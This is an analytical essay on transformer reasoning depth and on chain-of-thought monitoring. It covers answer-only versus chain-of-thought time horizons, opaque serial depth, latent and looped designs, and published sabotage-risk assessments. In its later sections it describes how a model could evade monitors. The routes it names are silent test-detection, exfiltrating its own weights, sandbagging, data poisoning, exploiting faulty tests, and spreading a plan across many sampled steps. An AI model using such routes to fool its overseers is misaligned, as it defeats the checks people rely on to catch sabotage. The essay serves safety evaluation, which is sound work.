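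| Proportional to log n | only problems in L | only problems in AC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | all regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | everything that circuits with about n gates can compute, including all regular languages |
| Polynomial in n | exactly P | exactly P/poly |

Li and colleagues prove their results for long chains by having the model write the output of one gate at a time. Suppose a circuit applies NOT to its first input and then combines the result with its second input using AND. The model writes the result of the NOT, then uses it in the next pass to compute the AND. A circuit with a million gates takes a million tokens, regardless of its depth.

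Chains whose length grows only with log n add little because so few different chains are possible. Ten yes-or-no tokens allow 1,024 chains, and a shallow circuit can check them all at once and pick the consistent one. With 1,000 such tokens, there are far too many chains to check this way. Merrill and Sabharwal hadn't found any specific problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Short chains can still be useful in practice, since the theorems are about inputs that grow without limit.

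The two papers put the limit without written reasoning in different classes because they assume different arithmetic. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision increase slowly with the length of the text, while Li and colleagues, for their AC⁰ result, keep it fixed and round after every operation. They also differ in the last row because Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal require one transformer for all lengths.

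Some of the separation depends on unproven assumptions. Most complexity theorists expect TC⁰ to be smaller than NC¹, the class that contains the cup-tracking problem. If the two classes are equal, a transformer might be able to solve that problem without writing. Merrill and Sabharwal's results on what transformers can do with written steps also assume idealised attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers, but their results on what transformers can't do hold without these changes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

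Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks, because a proof that some transformer can solve a problem doesn't show that training will find that transformer. Three of the tasks were composing permutations (the cup puzzle), repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime, and evaluating a circuit of logic gates. In these three, each result seems to depend on the one before. The fourth task was adding numbers and keeping the remainder, and a model can do much of that work in parallel.

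On the cup puzzle, transformers without a chain of thought usually scored about 20%, no better than choosing one of five cups at random. Transformers with a chain of thought did well once they had more than a few layers, even though an attempt counted as a success only if the model predicted every token in the chain correctly.

### Opaque serial depth

The theorems don't give a number for any particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed opaque serial depth to provide one. They expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass because, under widely believed assumptions, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

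One way to measure a network's depth is to write its calculations as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path through the circuit. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

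Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth = the minimum, over all circuits of allowed size, of the longest path through the circuit

The allowed circuit size is polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without this limit, a circuit could store the right output for every possible input in an enormous table, which would make even a complicated network look shallow.

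The researchers then mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. In a standard transformer with a readable chain of thought, this is the depth of one forward pass, however long the chain is.

Their worked example is a small neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step), adds them (two steps) and applies the function (one step), for a total of four. The output also multiplies and adds but has no activation function, so it takes three. The whole network therefore takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

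The same method gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62 | 11,662 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grows 27-fold and the bound grows about 2.6-fold. At that rate, doubling the bound takes about eleven times as many parameters. The bound rises roughly in line with the number of layers, which grows about 2.4-fold. Widening the layers has much less effect, because it only adds terms to sums that the circuit can compute in parallel. Doubling the width adds about 8 steps to a layer that already has between 169 and about 200.

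A model can also grow without getting deeper. The researchers' automatic calculator gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion total parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, and the researchers conclude that they probably have lower depth than models that use the whole network. However, the mixture-of-experts model also has only 28 layers, and the researchers set its text length at 512 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Gemma.

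### Why the bound doesn't convert into minutes

Most of the steps in Gemma 3 27B's bound of 11,662 are small pieces of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers in a long sum. Nobody knows how many of them make up what a person would call one step of an argument, so the bound doesn't mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning in one pass.

The real depth could also be far below the bound. A hand calculation gave 8,754 for Gemma 3 12B, while a program gave 11,268 because it missed some shortcuts. A better circuit might be shallower than either.

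Even an exact figure for depth would not reflect what the model has learned. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate their bounds from a model's design alone, so a Gemma model with random weights has the same bound as the trained one, though it can't answer anything. Training determines how much of the available depth the model uses productively.

The time a task takes a person is a different measure from the number of dependent steps it requires. A model reads faster and remembers more than a person, but a task that takes a person one minute may require more dependent steps than the model's layers can perform. Two models with the same depth could therefore have very different answer-only horizons.

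The bound is more useful for comparing designs. Before anyone has tested a new model, a large increase in the bound over the previous model would be a warning that the answer-only horizon might rise sharply.

### Which horizon does each kind of scaling raise?

Companies usually change several things at once between one model and the next, so readers can't tell from the published horizons what each change contributed. For most kinds of scaling, the evidence comes from small models or accuracy scores.

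**Larger pretraining** should raise both horizons. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. With more of it, the model remembers more facts and learns better procedures for a single pass, and it can use both at every step of a written chain. The measurements fit this but don't prove it. Among the open models that He and colleagues tested, the largest solved the most maths problems without a written chain, and Ward and colleagues found that the two horizons grew at similar rates until GPT-4.

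Whether pretraining changes the ratio depends on what improves. If each forward pass can do twice as much work, both horizons might double, leaving the ratio unchanged. But if each pass becomes more reliable, the horizon with chain-of-thought could grow more. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and has to get every step right. It completes a 69-step chain about half the time. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it can complete a 138-step chain about as often, though its success rate on a single step has only risen from 99% to 99.5%. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the effect may be different in practice.

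**Adding layers** should raise the answer-only horizon most directly, because it allows more dependent steps before the first token of the answer. Small transformers trained on one task provide good evidence for this. In He and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of layers let a transformer keep track of nearly four times as many rotations without writing them down. Li and colleagues found that on serial tasks, transformers without a chain of thought either needed a great many layers or failed at every depth tested.

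Nobody has published a similar test of frontier models, so the size of the effect on their horizons is a guess. The number of layers would probably have to grow quickly for depth alone to double the horizon every year. In the Gemma family, it grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. Better use of existing layers may therefore explain more of the past growth in the horizon than added layers do, though companies rarely disclose how many layers their best models have.

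Extra layers should also help with chain-of-thought, since they let the model do more serial computation for each token. But a model using chain-of-thought can also do more serial computation by writing more tokens, so it depends less on extra layers.

**Reinforcement learning on reasoning** rewards a model for solving problems correctly, often after it writes a chain of thought. It should mainly raise the with-CoT horizon, because it teaches the model which steps to write, when to check them and when to try something else. The main evidence is that the two horizons began to grow at different rates after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the capability gains since then to reasoning in text rather than to more reasoning in a single pass.

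That interpretation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers also changed their training data, model sizes and chain-of-thought length during this period. A company could isolate it by measuring both horizons on the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

The training could raise or lower answer-only ability. It changes the same weights that the model uses when it answers immediately, so some improvements may carry over. But it could also make the model dependent on writing out its reasoning, which may be why the models that He and colleagues tested didn't use the shallow solutions to some puzzles.

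Letting a trained model reason at greater length can, by definition, raise only the with-CoT horizon, because an answer-only test forbids the extra text. The theorems apply most directly to this kind of scaling, since they hold the model fixed and vary only the number of tokens.

The gain has limits. Merrill and Sabharwal note that polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P, but that running a large transformer that many times is probably impractical. Extra text also doesn't help a model that lacks the necessary knowledge or keeps repeating the same mistake. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains that adding filler instead of reasoning adds parallel computation but hardly any serial computation.

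Developers can train a new model on chains of thought written by an older one. This should raise the with-CoT horizon, because the new model learns to write similar chains. It might also raise the answer-only horizon if the model learns to reach the same conclusions without all the steps in between.

The second effect is conjecture for large models, but Li and colleagues tested something like it in small ones. They trained some transformers to predict the intermediate results as well as the answer, without letting them read those results back. These transformers did better than ones trained only on the answers. When they had few layers, they did well on the addition task for lists of moderate length but still couldn't do the cup puzzle reliably. Training on intermediate results seems to have helped the models find parallel solutions where these exist, without removing the limit on serial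 steps.

If this also holds for frontier models, training on old chains of thought would raise answer-only scores most on problems that have a shortcut and least on problems where every step depends on the previous one.

### Designs that reason without text

A company could also remove the limit on serial steps by designing the model to send the output of its last layer straight back to the first layer, without turning it into a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and Astral Codex Ten calls it "neuralese recurrence".

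Developers have a reason to try this because a token carries little information. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each one conveys at most 18 bits. The internal state of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers at each layer, and the model loses most of that detail when it picks a single token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how the bound on opaque serial depth grows in several designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in the internal state, and C the number of latent reasoning steps. O means the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

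| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with a readable chain | O(L × (log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network, which passes its state from each token to the next | O((L + T) × log D) |
| Transformer with an unreadable latent chain | O(L × C × (log T + log D)) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | no bound in terms of L, T and D |

In a standard transformer, the length of the text has little effect on the bound. Doubling the text would add only 20 steps to Gemma 3 27B's bound of 11,662. In a recurrent network, the state can keep changing along the text, so doubling a long text roughly doubles the bound. With a latent chain, each latent step adds another full pass through the model. If Gemma 3 27B could take 1,000 latent steps between readable tokens, its bound would be about 11.7 million.

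The third row could also apply to a standard transformer if its written chain stopped being readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect current chains to be readable because models learn to write mainly from human text, but they warn that much more reinforcement learning could weaken this effect. A model whose chain was in a private code would have the opaque depth of a latent reasoner, although a tester could still block the chain by forbidding all writing.

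Readable intermediate text doesn't always explain the reasoning, either. Text diffusion models produce a whole draft at once and revise it several times. If people can read every draft, the opaque serial depth is only the depth of one revision. But if the answer changes from 8 in one draft to 7 in the next, the reader still doesn't know why.

Recurrent depth, also known as looping, is a more limited design in which the model runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. A model that runs 60 layers four times does as many layers of work per token as a 240-layer model, without extra parameters. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that looping can extend what transformers solve beyond TC⁰ if the number of loops grows with input length. For the cup puzzle, about log n loops would be enough, since merging the rearrangements in pairs takes one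 more round each time the list doubles. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) finds that this advantage doesn't depend on several finer details of the design, such as the type of attention.

If the number of loops is fixed, the theoretical limit doesn't change, but the model has more depth to use before it reaches that limit. The extra depth could greatly raise the answer-only horizon on tasks of ordinary length.

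Looping or latent steps could make the answer-only horizon jump. Adding layers to a conventional model is gradual and makes the model larger, but a company can introduce either of these designs between one model and the next. Both would still operate when the model is forbidden to write, so the answer-only horizon would include whatever reasoning they make possible. The with-CoT horizon might also rise, because the model would do more computation for each written step. The ratio would fall only if the answer-only horizon grew by a larger factor.

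The bounds describe only what a design allows, and a model would still have to learn to use the extra depth. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested this by training five versions of the same small model from scratch to find connections in a network of linked points. One answered directly, one wrote a chain of thought, one used pause tokens and two reasoned internally.

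The two latent versions did better than the others when the connections were longer than any in their training. The researchers traced how one of them worked. At each internal step, the model added to its list the points reachable from those it had already found, and it could repeat this search for as long as necessary. Its training included no written steps to imitate. This is good evidence that training can produce real serial reasoning inside a model, but only for a small model and a single artificial task.

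*Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* (Piacente, 2026) reports on BDH-CQ, a latent-reasoning model with 150 million parameters from the company Pathway. BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of 400 visual puzzles from the public ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, with two attempts at each, at a computing cost of about 0.07 cents per puzzle. That is close to GPT-5.5's answer-only score of 28%, but the comparison is rough because the puzzles and the number of attempts may have differed. BDH-CQ also did well mainly on the simpler transformations.

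### Do frontier models already use them?

None of the models in METR's early 2026 assessment could do long serial reasoning without writing out a chain of thought, so the uncertainty is about GPT-6 Astra, which came later.

On 1 September 2026, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. A TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) says the reported technique was recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

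Commentators disagree about how much of this is established. Astral Codex Ten writes as though neuralese recurrence has arrived. Six days after Astra's release began, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors" and questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. They may partly mean different things by recurrence. Looping within each token adds a limited amount of hidden computation, whereas passing an unreadable state from token to token could let hidden reasoning continue indefinitely.

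Astra's scores fit the limited kind better. When it answers immediately, it does far better than GPT-5.5 on chains of look-ups and visual puzzles, but still does badly on sudoku and KenKen, which have many interlocking entries. A model that could do several times as much serial work per token, but not an unlimited amount, might well produce this pattern. A conventional model with better training might well produce it too, so we can't tell from the scores which design OpenAI used.

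If looping did cause the jump, it may be partly a one-off. Going from one run through the layers to four would quadruple the depth, but quadrupling it again would take sixteen runs, and each run adds to the time and cost of every token. Growth in the answer-only horizon could then slow after Astra, though it would be more likely to continue if the gains came from better training, or if OpenAI later let models reason across many tokens without writing.

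## What would a falling ratio say about reliance on readable reasoning?

A falling ratio means written reasoning extends the length of task a model can do by a smaller factor than before. This is bad for CoT monitoring if the model can now do longer tasks without writing. But the ratio can also fall for harmless reasons, and the amount of reasoning hidden from a monitor can grow even while the ratio rises.

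### The argument from necessity

The main reason to care about the ratio is an argument that Korbak and colleagues made in 2025. In simple terms, it goes like this:

1. The most dangerous things a model could do on its own require long planning, in which each step depends on earlier ones.
2. A transformer can do only a limited amount of such reasoning in its forward passes, so it has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought.
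3. People can read the chain of thought, because models learn to write mainly from human text.
4. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can therefore see the plan before the model carries it out.

Korbak and colleagues say that current models have the "externalized reasoning property", which means that on hard enough tasks they must use the chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand it by default. The ratio is evidence only about whether models need to write out their reasoning. It doesn't show whether harmful plans are long or whether people can understand what the models write.

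A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from a necessity to do so. For example, a model might write out the sum of two prices even though it could give the total immediately. Monitoring can still catch misbehaviour that a model describes out of habit. But a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety in this case, because the model could have done the harmful part of its reasoning without writing it out.

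A model that writes out its reasoning only from habit might also stop writing down incriminating thoughts if it learned that a monitor was reading them, or if its developer penalised long chains of thought during training. A model that needs the text can't simply stop writing, though it might learn to disguise what it writes.

Nobody knows how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning. A model that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a faulty test might have managed the exploit without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues note that the usual tests of whether a chain of thought is honest don't show whether the model needed to write it or did so out of habit.

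Testing the same model with and without written reasoning comes closer to separating them. If the model succeeds only when it can write, it probably needed the text. But it may just lack practice at answering immediately, as He and colleagues found with puzzles that their models could in principle have solved without a chain of thought. A high ratio can therefore make written reasoning look more necessary than it is.

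Korbak and colleagues also recommend testing monitors directly by measuring how often they catch AI agents misbehaving in simulated settings. They cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) as an example, and again when they suggest testing whether models can hide malicious reasoning without having been trained against a monitor. Such experiments test the argument's conclusion rather than only one of its premises, as the ratio does.

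The conclusion could fail even if a model has to write a lot. Suppose an agent that manages a company's backups tries to copy its own weights to an outside server. It may need to reason at length about file sizes, bandwidth and quiet hours, but a monitor would expect a backup agent to think about these. The incriminating part is the choice of destination, which may take so little thought that the model never writes it down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more without it.

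### How Anthropic has used the comparison

Anthropic has used answer-only horizons as evidence that its models would struggle to plan sabotage in secret. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has an answer-only horizon in maths of about 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeats each problem five times, and 2.4 minutes if it doesn't. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment from the same month, repeats these figures.

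Both sets of figures use Greenblatt's maths problems and his estimates of their difficulty, so they aren't an independent check on his figure of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't give a with-CoT horizon, so they don't provide a ratio.

From these results and Opus 4.6's sabotage scores, Anthropic concludes that the model probably can't "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" without being easily detected. The model would have to rederive the plan because it doesn't automatically carry its private thoughts from one conversation to the next. If it never writes the plan down, it has to work it out again each time it gets a chance to act, so it could follow only plans short enough to work out each time.

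Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes Claude Mythos Preview's maths horizon as "much higher" with CoT than without it. The public version gives neither figure, and Anthropic states in a footnote that it has removed some content to protect its intellectual property.

Outside readers therefore know which horizon is longer, but not by how much. "Much higher" could describe a ratio of 10 or 1,000. They also can't tell whether the answer-only horizon grew after Opus 4.6, which matters more for monitoring. Anthropic says it has shown the full text to an internal stress-testing team and will show it to some external reviewers.

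The update also describes a test of whether the model's reasoning means what it appears to mean. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase and checked whether the model could still solve them. If the model had hidden information in particular wording, the paraphrase should have destroyed that information and lowered its score. The model did just as well with the paraphrase.

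The paraphrase test is useful because the ratio doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable. A model that reasoned in a private code would still do much better with its chain of thought than without it, so its ratio would be high even though no monitor could understand the text. The gap between Mythos Preview's two time horizons suggests that it needs its written reasoning, and the paraphrase test suggests that it uses the ordinary meaning of the words.

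Neither result shows that the text contains all of the model's reasoning. Mythos Preview benefits a little from filler such as "1 2 3", so it can do some useful work while writing unrelated text. Anthropic considers this ability much weaker than step-by-step reasoning in a private code, and significantly less risky, because the extra work must be almost entirely parallel.

Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It argues only that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in the text, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it beyond what fits in a single forward pass. Mythos Preview should therefore be much worse at doing complex tasks that benefit from such reasoning covertly than openly.

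### Does the result carry over from maths to sabotage?

Anthropic is concerned about sabotage, but its evidence about the two horizons comes from maths. It acknowledges that none of its tests capture the specific tasks a saboteur would have to do, such as secretly copying model weights. It also has not broadly assessed which of these tasks its models can do without extended thinking. Some, such as subtle sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), may not need much extended thinking.

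Maths is probably a favourable case for the argument, because it is one of the subjects that written reasoning helps most. A saboteur would also have to predict what a monitor might find suspicious, and reasoning models showed no consistent advantage in tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. If written reasoning adds little to this skill, a model might be able to use it almost as well in silence, and a large ratio in maths would be a poor guide to the ratio for this skill.

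The argument is more convincing for sabotage that resembles a long technical project. A model that tried to run itself on an outside server would have to get past security controls, move its files, set up software and pay for computing power. Each stage depends on how the previous one went, so it would be hard to plan them all in a few forward passes. Anthropic thinks a model attempting this would probably have to make its intentions obvious in its written reasoning.

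The paraphrase test raises a similar question. In February, Anthropic argued that maths is among the subjects that should benefit most from reasoning that people can't read, so if Opus 4.6 doesn't use such reasoning there, it probably doesn't use it elsewhere. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) suggests instead that simple reasoning about flattery, cheating or scheming might benefit more from being unreadable. A model deciding whether to cheat on a hard problem, for example, could earn a higher reward in training if its reasoning didn't alert a monitor.

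Anthropic and METR seem to have in mind different reasons why a model's reasoning might be unreadable. A model might develop a private shorthand because it is efficient, and maths is a sensible place to look for that. A model might also write unclearly to hide something, but it normally has nothing to hide when it solves an equation. The paraphrase test is therefore good evidence against an efficient shorthand but weak evidence about concealment, which is the greater concern with a scheming model. METR classed its objection as minor because it was very unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

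A later disclosure makes it somewhat less certain that the reasoning is readable. In February, Anthropic wrote that it didn't train its models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way. The April update reports a technical error that gave the software that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether it significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Such training could teach a model to leave unflattering thoughts out of its written reasoning without changing either of its time horizons.

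METR had a more serious objection to the evidence on unwritten reasoning. It found that Anthropic's February report lacked direct measurements with full elicitation, meaning tests designed to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible. METR wanted tests that either put about as much pressure on the model as training does or turn its reasoning off. Anthropic's March revision resolved some of METR's objections but not this one.

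METR became more concerned after its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 and other recent frontier models can sometimes evade monitoring competently with their reasoning turned off. METR hadn't yet tested Opus 4.6 but expected it to succeed too. METR gave no success rates, so this is weak evidence about how often evasion works. But Opus 4.5 has an answer-only maths horizon of only about three minutes, so a short maths horizon apparently doesn't rule out successful evasion.

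The published sabotage scores are also less reliable than they look. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably does worse than reported. Worse performance makes the model look somewhat safer, but METR became a little more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered problems.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6's limited ability to reason in secret and handle long-term plans would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards. It also agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its review covers only the February report, so it doesn't endorse the comparison Anthropic made for Mythos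 Preview in April.

### Why the ratio might fall

The meaning of a fall depends on which horizon changed and why. The table uses the invented model from earlier, which has a horizon of 480 minutes with CoT and 3 minutes without. In the past, its with-CoT horizon doubled every 180 days and its answer-only horizon every 360 days. Each row after the first describes a different way for the reported ratio to fall from 160 to 80 within 360 days.

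| What happened | With-CoT horizon | Answer-only horizon | Reported ratio | Change in what the model can do without writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 480 minutes | 3 minutes | 160 | – |
| Answer-only progress sped up | 1,920 minutes | 24 minutes | 80 | 8 times as long |
| With-CoT progress stalled | 480 minutes | 6 minutes | 80 | twice as long, as on the old trend |
| The developer shortened the chains of thought | 240 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 | none |
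| The with-CoT test ran out of long tasks | 480 minutes reported, 1,920 in reality | 6 minutes | 80 | twice as long, as on the old trend |
| The tester added questions that the model can answer from memory | 480 minutes | 6 minutes reported, 3 in reality | 80 | none |

A falling ratio means that unseen reasoning is growing faster than before only if progress without CoT has sped up. The ratio can also fall because progress with CoT stalls or the test runs out of long tasks. In those cases, the horizon without CoT keeps doubling at the same rate as when the ratio was rising, so the fall gives no new information about unseen reasoning.

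A stall and a lack of long tasks also produce the same reported figures, even though the true ratio is 80 if the model has stalled and 320 and still rising if the test lacks long tasks. A tester can often tell the two cases apart by checking whether the model succeeds on nearly all of the longest tasks.

Chains of thought could realistically get shorter, because developers pay for every token a model writes. Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty on length could make a model skip important steps. The with-CoT horizon might then fall, lowering the ratio even if the model's forward passes could do no more than before. If the model instead learned to do several of the old steps within one pass, its answer-only horizon would probably rise too, and the falling ratio would be a real warning.

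A ratio can also fall because the model has already seen the test questions. Opus 4.6 scores highly on AIME 2025 without written reasoning, which Anthropic attributes to leaked answers. Most of these problems take experienced people at least ten minutes, so a tester who relied on the score might conclude that the model's answer-only horizon is over ten minutes. On Greenblatt's uncontaminated problems, it is about 3.3 minutes. If the with-CoT horizon stayed the same, using the AIME figure would reduce the ratio by about two thirds or more.

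A fall in the ratio is harder to interpret when it comes from better testing. If a developer trained a model to answer immediately, or a tester found a prompt that brought out more of its ability, the answer-only horizon would rise and the ratio would fall, even though the model might already have been capable of this reasoning. The fall would be good evidence that monitors could miss more than people had thought, but not that the danger was new.

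If the ratio fell with GPT-6 Astra, the most likely cause is faster answer-only progress. That progress is a reason for concern even if Astra's with-CoT horizon grew just as fast and the ratio never fell.

### How risk can grow while the ratio rises

The ratio can also rise while monitoring gets less reliable. Suppose a model has horizons of 1 minute without CoT and 60 minutes with it, and its successor has horizons of 10 minutes and 2,400 minutes. The ratio has risen from 60 to 240, but the successor can do tasks ten times as long without writing out any reasoning.

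Suppose a person needs five minutes to make a harmful inference, such as that a certain log file is the only record of a transfer. If both answer-only curves have a slope of 0.9, the first model gets this right about 11% of the time without writing out its reasoning, and its successor about 71%. We can calculate these rates from the answer-only horizon and slope, but not from the ratio.

The ratio can also rise when unseen reasoning hasn't changed. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have the same answer-only maths horizon of about 3.3 minutes, while METR's estimate of the with-CoT horizon on software tasks rose from 320 minutes to about 12 hours. Dividing the software horizon by the maths horizon gives roughly 97 for Opus 4.5 and 218 for Opus 4.6. These aren't valid ratios because they mix maths with software, but they show how the ratio can more than double while the answer-only horizon stays the same.

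The ratio would be more useful if harmful tasks got harder as models improved. Developers use AI models to monitor other models and to review code, so better models may also mean better defences. In the example, the with-CoT horizon grew 40-fold. If better defences also made the five-minute inference 40 times longer, it would take 200 minutes, and the successor's 10-minute horizon without CoT would cover a twentieth of it, down from a fifth. A rising ratio would then correctly indicate that secret sabotage had become harder.

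There isn't much evidence on whether sabotage gets harder as models improve. It seems plausible for breaking into a well-defended computer system, because better models help both attackers and defenders. It seems less plausible for deliberately doing poor work on a research task, which needn't get harder when the monitor improves, although hiding the poor work might. Using the ratio as a safety indicator also assumes that the difficulty of sabotage grows exactly as fast as the with-CoT horizon, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

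### How much unseen reasoning is dangerous?

Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for some single decisions. In that time, a model might decide whether to follow an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to choose. They think three minutes is probably not enough for complex, long-term reasoning about gaining power, such as deciding to collude with other copies of the model or to "training-game", which roughly means behaving well in training for strategic reasons.

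Even the single decisions could weaken a safety assessment. Anthropic worries that a model with hidden goals could silently work out whether it is being tested and then behave well only during tests. Its developer would see good behaviour and no sign of the reasoning behind it. Ward and colleagues think models with three-minute horizons may already be able to do this.

Ward and colleagues expect a horizon of 25 minutes to make much more subversion possible, and their June trend projected that horizon for 2030. The likely range for Astra, 15 to 40 minutes, already includes 25, though the estimate averages over very different abilities. Their thresholds are also judgements about what kind of thinking each decision needs. The thresholds would be more convincing if researchers timed people on realistic planning tasks and tested models on the same tasks without written reasoning.

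Anthropic's February report lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions for future models, but it doesn't set a limit in minutes. One is a new model, at least as capable as Opus 4.6, with a different reasoning mechanism that lets it do far more of its reasoning outside text that people can understand. Another is a "dramatic increase" in the ability to misbehave subtly, and a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena would clearly be reason for concern about this. If the reports about Astra's design are correct, a similar list at OpenAI might have required a new assessment.

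Reliability also affects where to set a threshold. A plan that requires five separate decisions, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 3% of the time. Anthropic argues that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model, retrain it or monitor it much more closely. A saboteur that must avoid mistakes is therefore limited to tasks well below its 50% horizon. Astra's 80% horizon, about a minute and a half, may be a better guide to what it could do in secret.

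A model could partly make up for poor reliability by waiting for a good opportunity. Anthropic tested this by telling Mythos Preview to attempt a secret task only when it was confident of success. With the most effective prompt, the model attempted one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and completed it undetected about 35% of the time. But the same prompt lowered its success rate per attempt on a second test, so Anthropic thinks the first result may be a coincidence.

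**Some harmful acts need very little reasoning.** Anthropic's February report rates kinds of sabotage by how often a model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be. It also rates how much monitoring and related safeguards reduce the risk.

| Kind of sabotage | Frequency of misbehaviour | Complexity | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | high | low | weak |
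| Targeted sabotage of safety research | low | high | moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | low | high | moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Copying its own weights and running elsewhere | low | high | moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | moderate | high | weak |
| Distorting government decisions | high | moderate | weak |

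The argument from necessity applies best to highly complex kinds of sabotage. For deliberately poor work, Anthropic relies mainly on evidence that the model has no consistent tendency to do it. METR found significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning about the three kinds in the table with low or moderate complexity: deliberately poor research, poisoned training data and distorted government decisions. METR objected that the case for each depends on Anthropic's assessment of the model's goals, which METR didn't think was sensitive enough. A short answer-only horizon does little to make up for that weakness when the sabotage takes little planning.

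**A model could also build up a plan over many outputs.** It might do reasoning that would take a human three minutes, take a small action, and continue from the result. Twenty such steps would add up to an hour of human reasoning without any step exceeding the answer-only horizon. An agent already works this way when it repairs a program through a series of tool calls.

Such a plan would have to leave traces, because the model needs somewhere to store its progress. Anthropic argues that the available channels, such as code and internal messages, are plain text that people or automatic monitors check. Anthropic thinks somebody would probably notice if a complicated plan spread to hundreds of copies of the model over several days. METR agrees about use inside the company, but points out that text can look harmless to people and still influence a model. The same text might also influence the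 AI monitoring system.

The share of activity that monitors check also matters. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitor checked at least 10% of most employees' use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and METR recommended increasing this to nearly 100%. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of checking each of twenty steps, it would check at least one about 88% of the time. But that step might be only a harmless-looking file edit, whereas a written plan would have shown what the edit was for.

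**A model may not have to work out the plan itself.** Anthropic acknowledges that someone could poison a model's training data with detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate with other copies. The model could then recall a long plan without deriving it, much as it can recall the answer to a leaked maths problem. A short answer-only horizon would limit it most when it had to adapt the plan to circumstances the attacker hadn't foreseen, which it would still need to do.

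## Would the ratio work as a published safety indicator?

The ratio would be a poor safety indicator on its own, because it can rise even as a model gets better at reasoning without chain-of-thought. It would be more useful if testers published it alongside both horizons and a direct test of how much a monitor can learn from the model's written reasoning.

### The proposal and a simpler alternative

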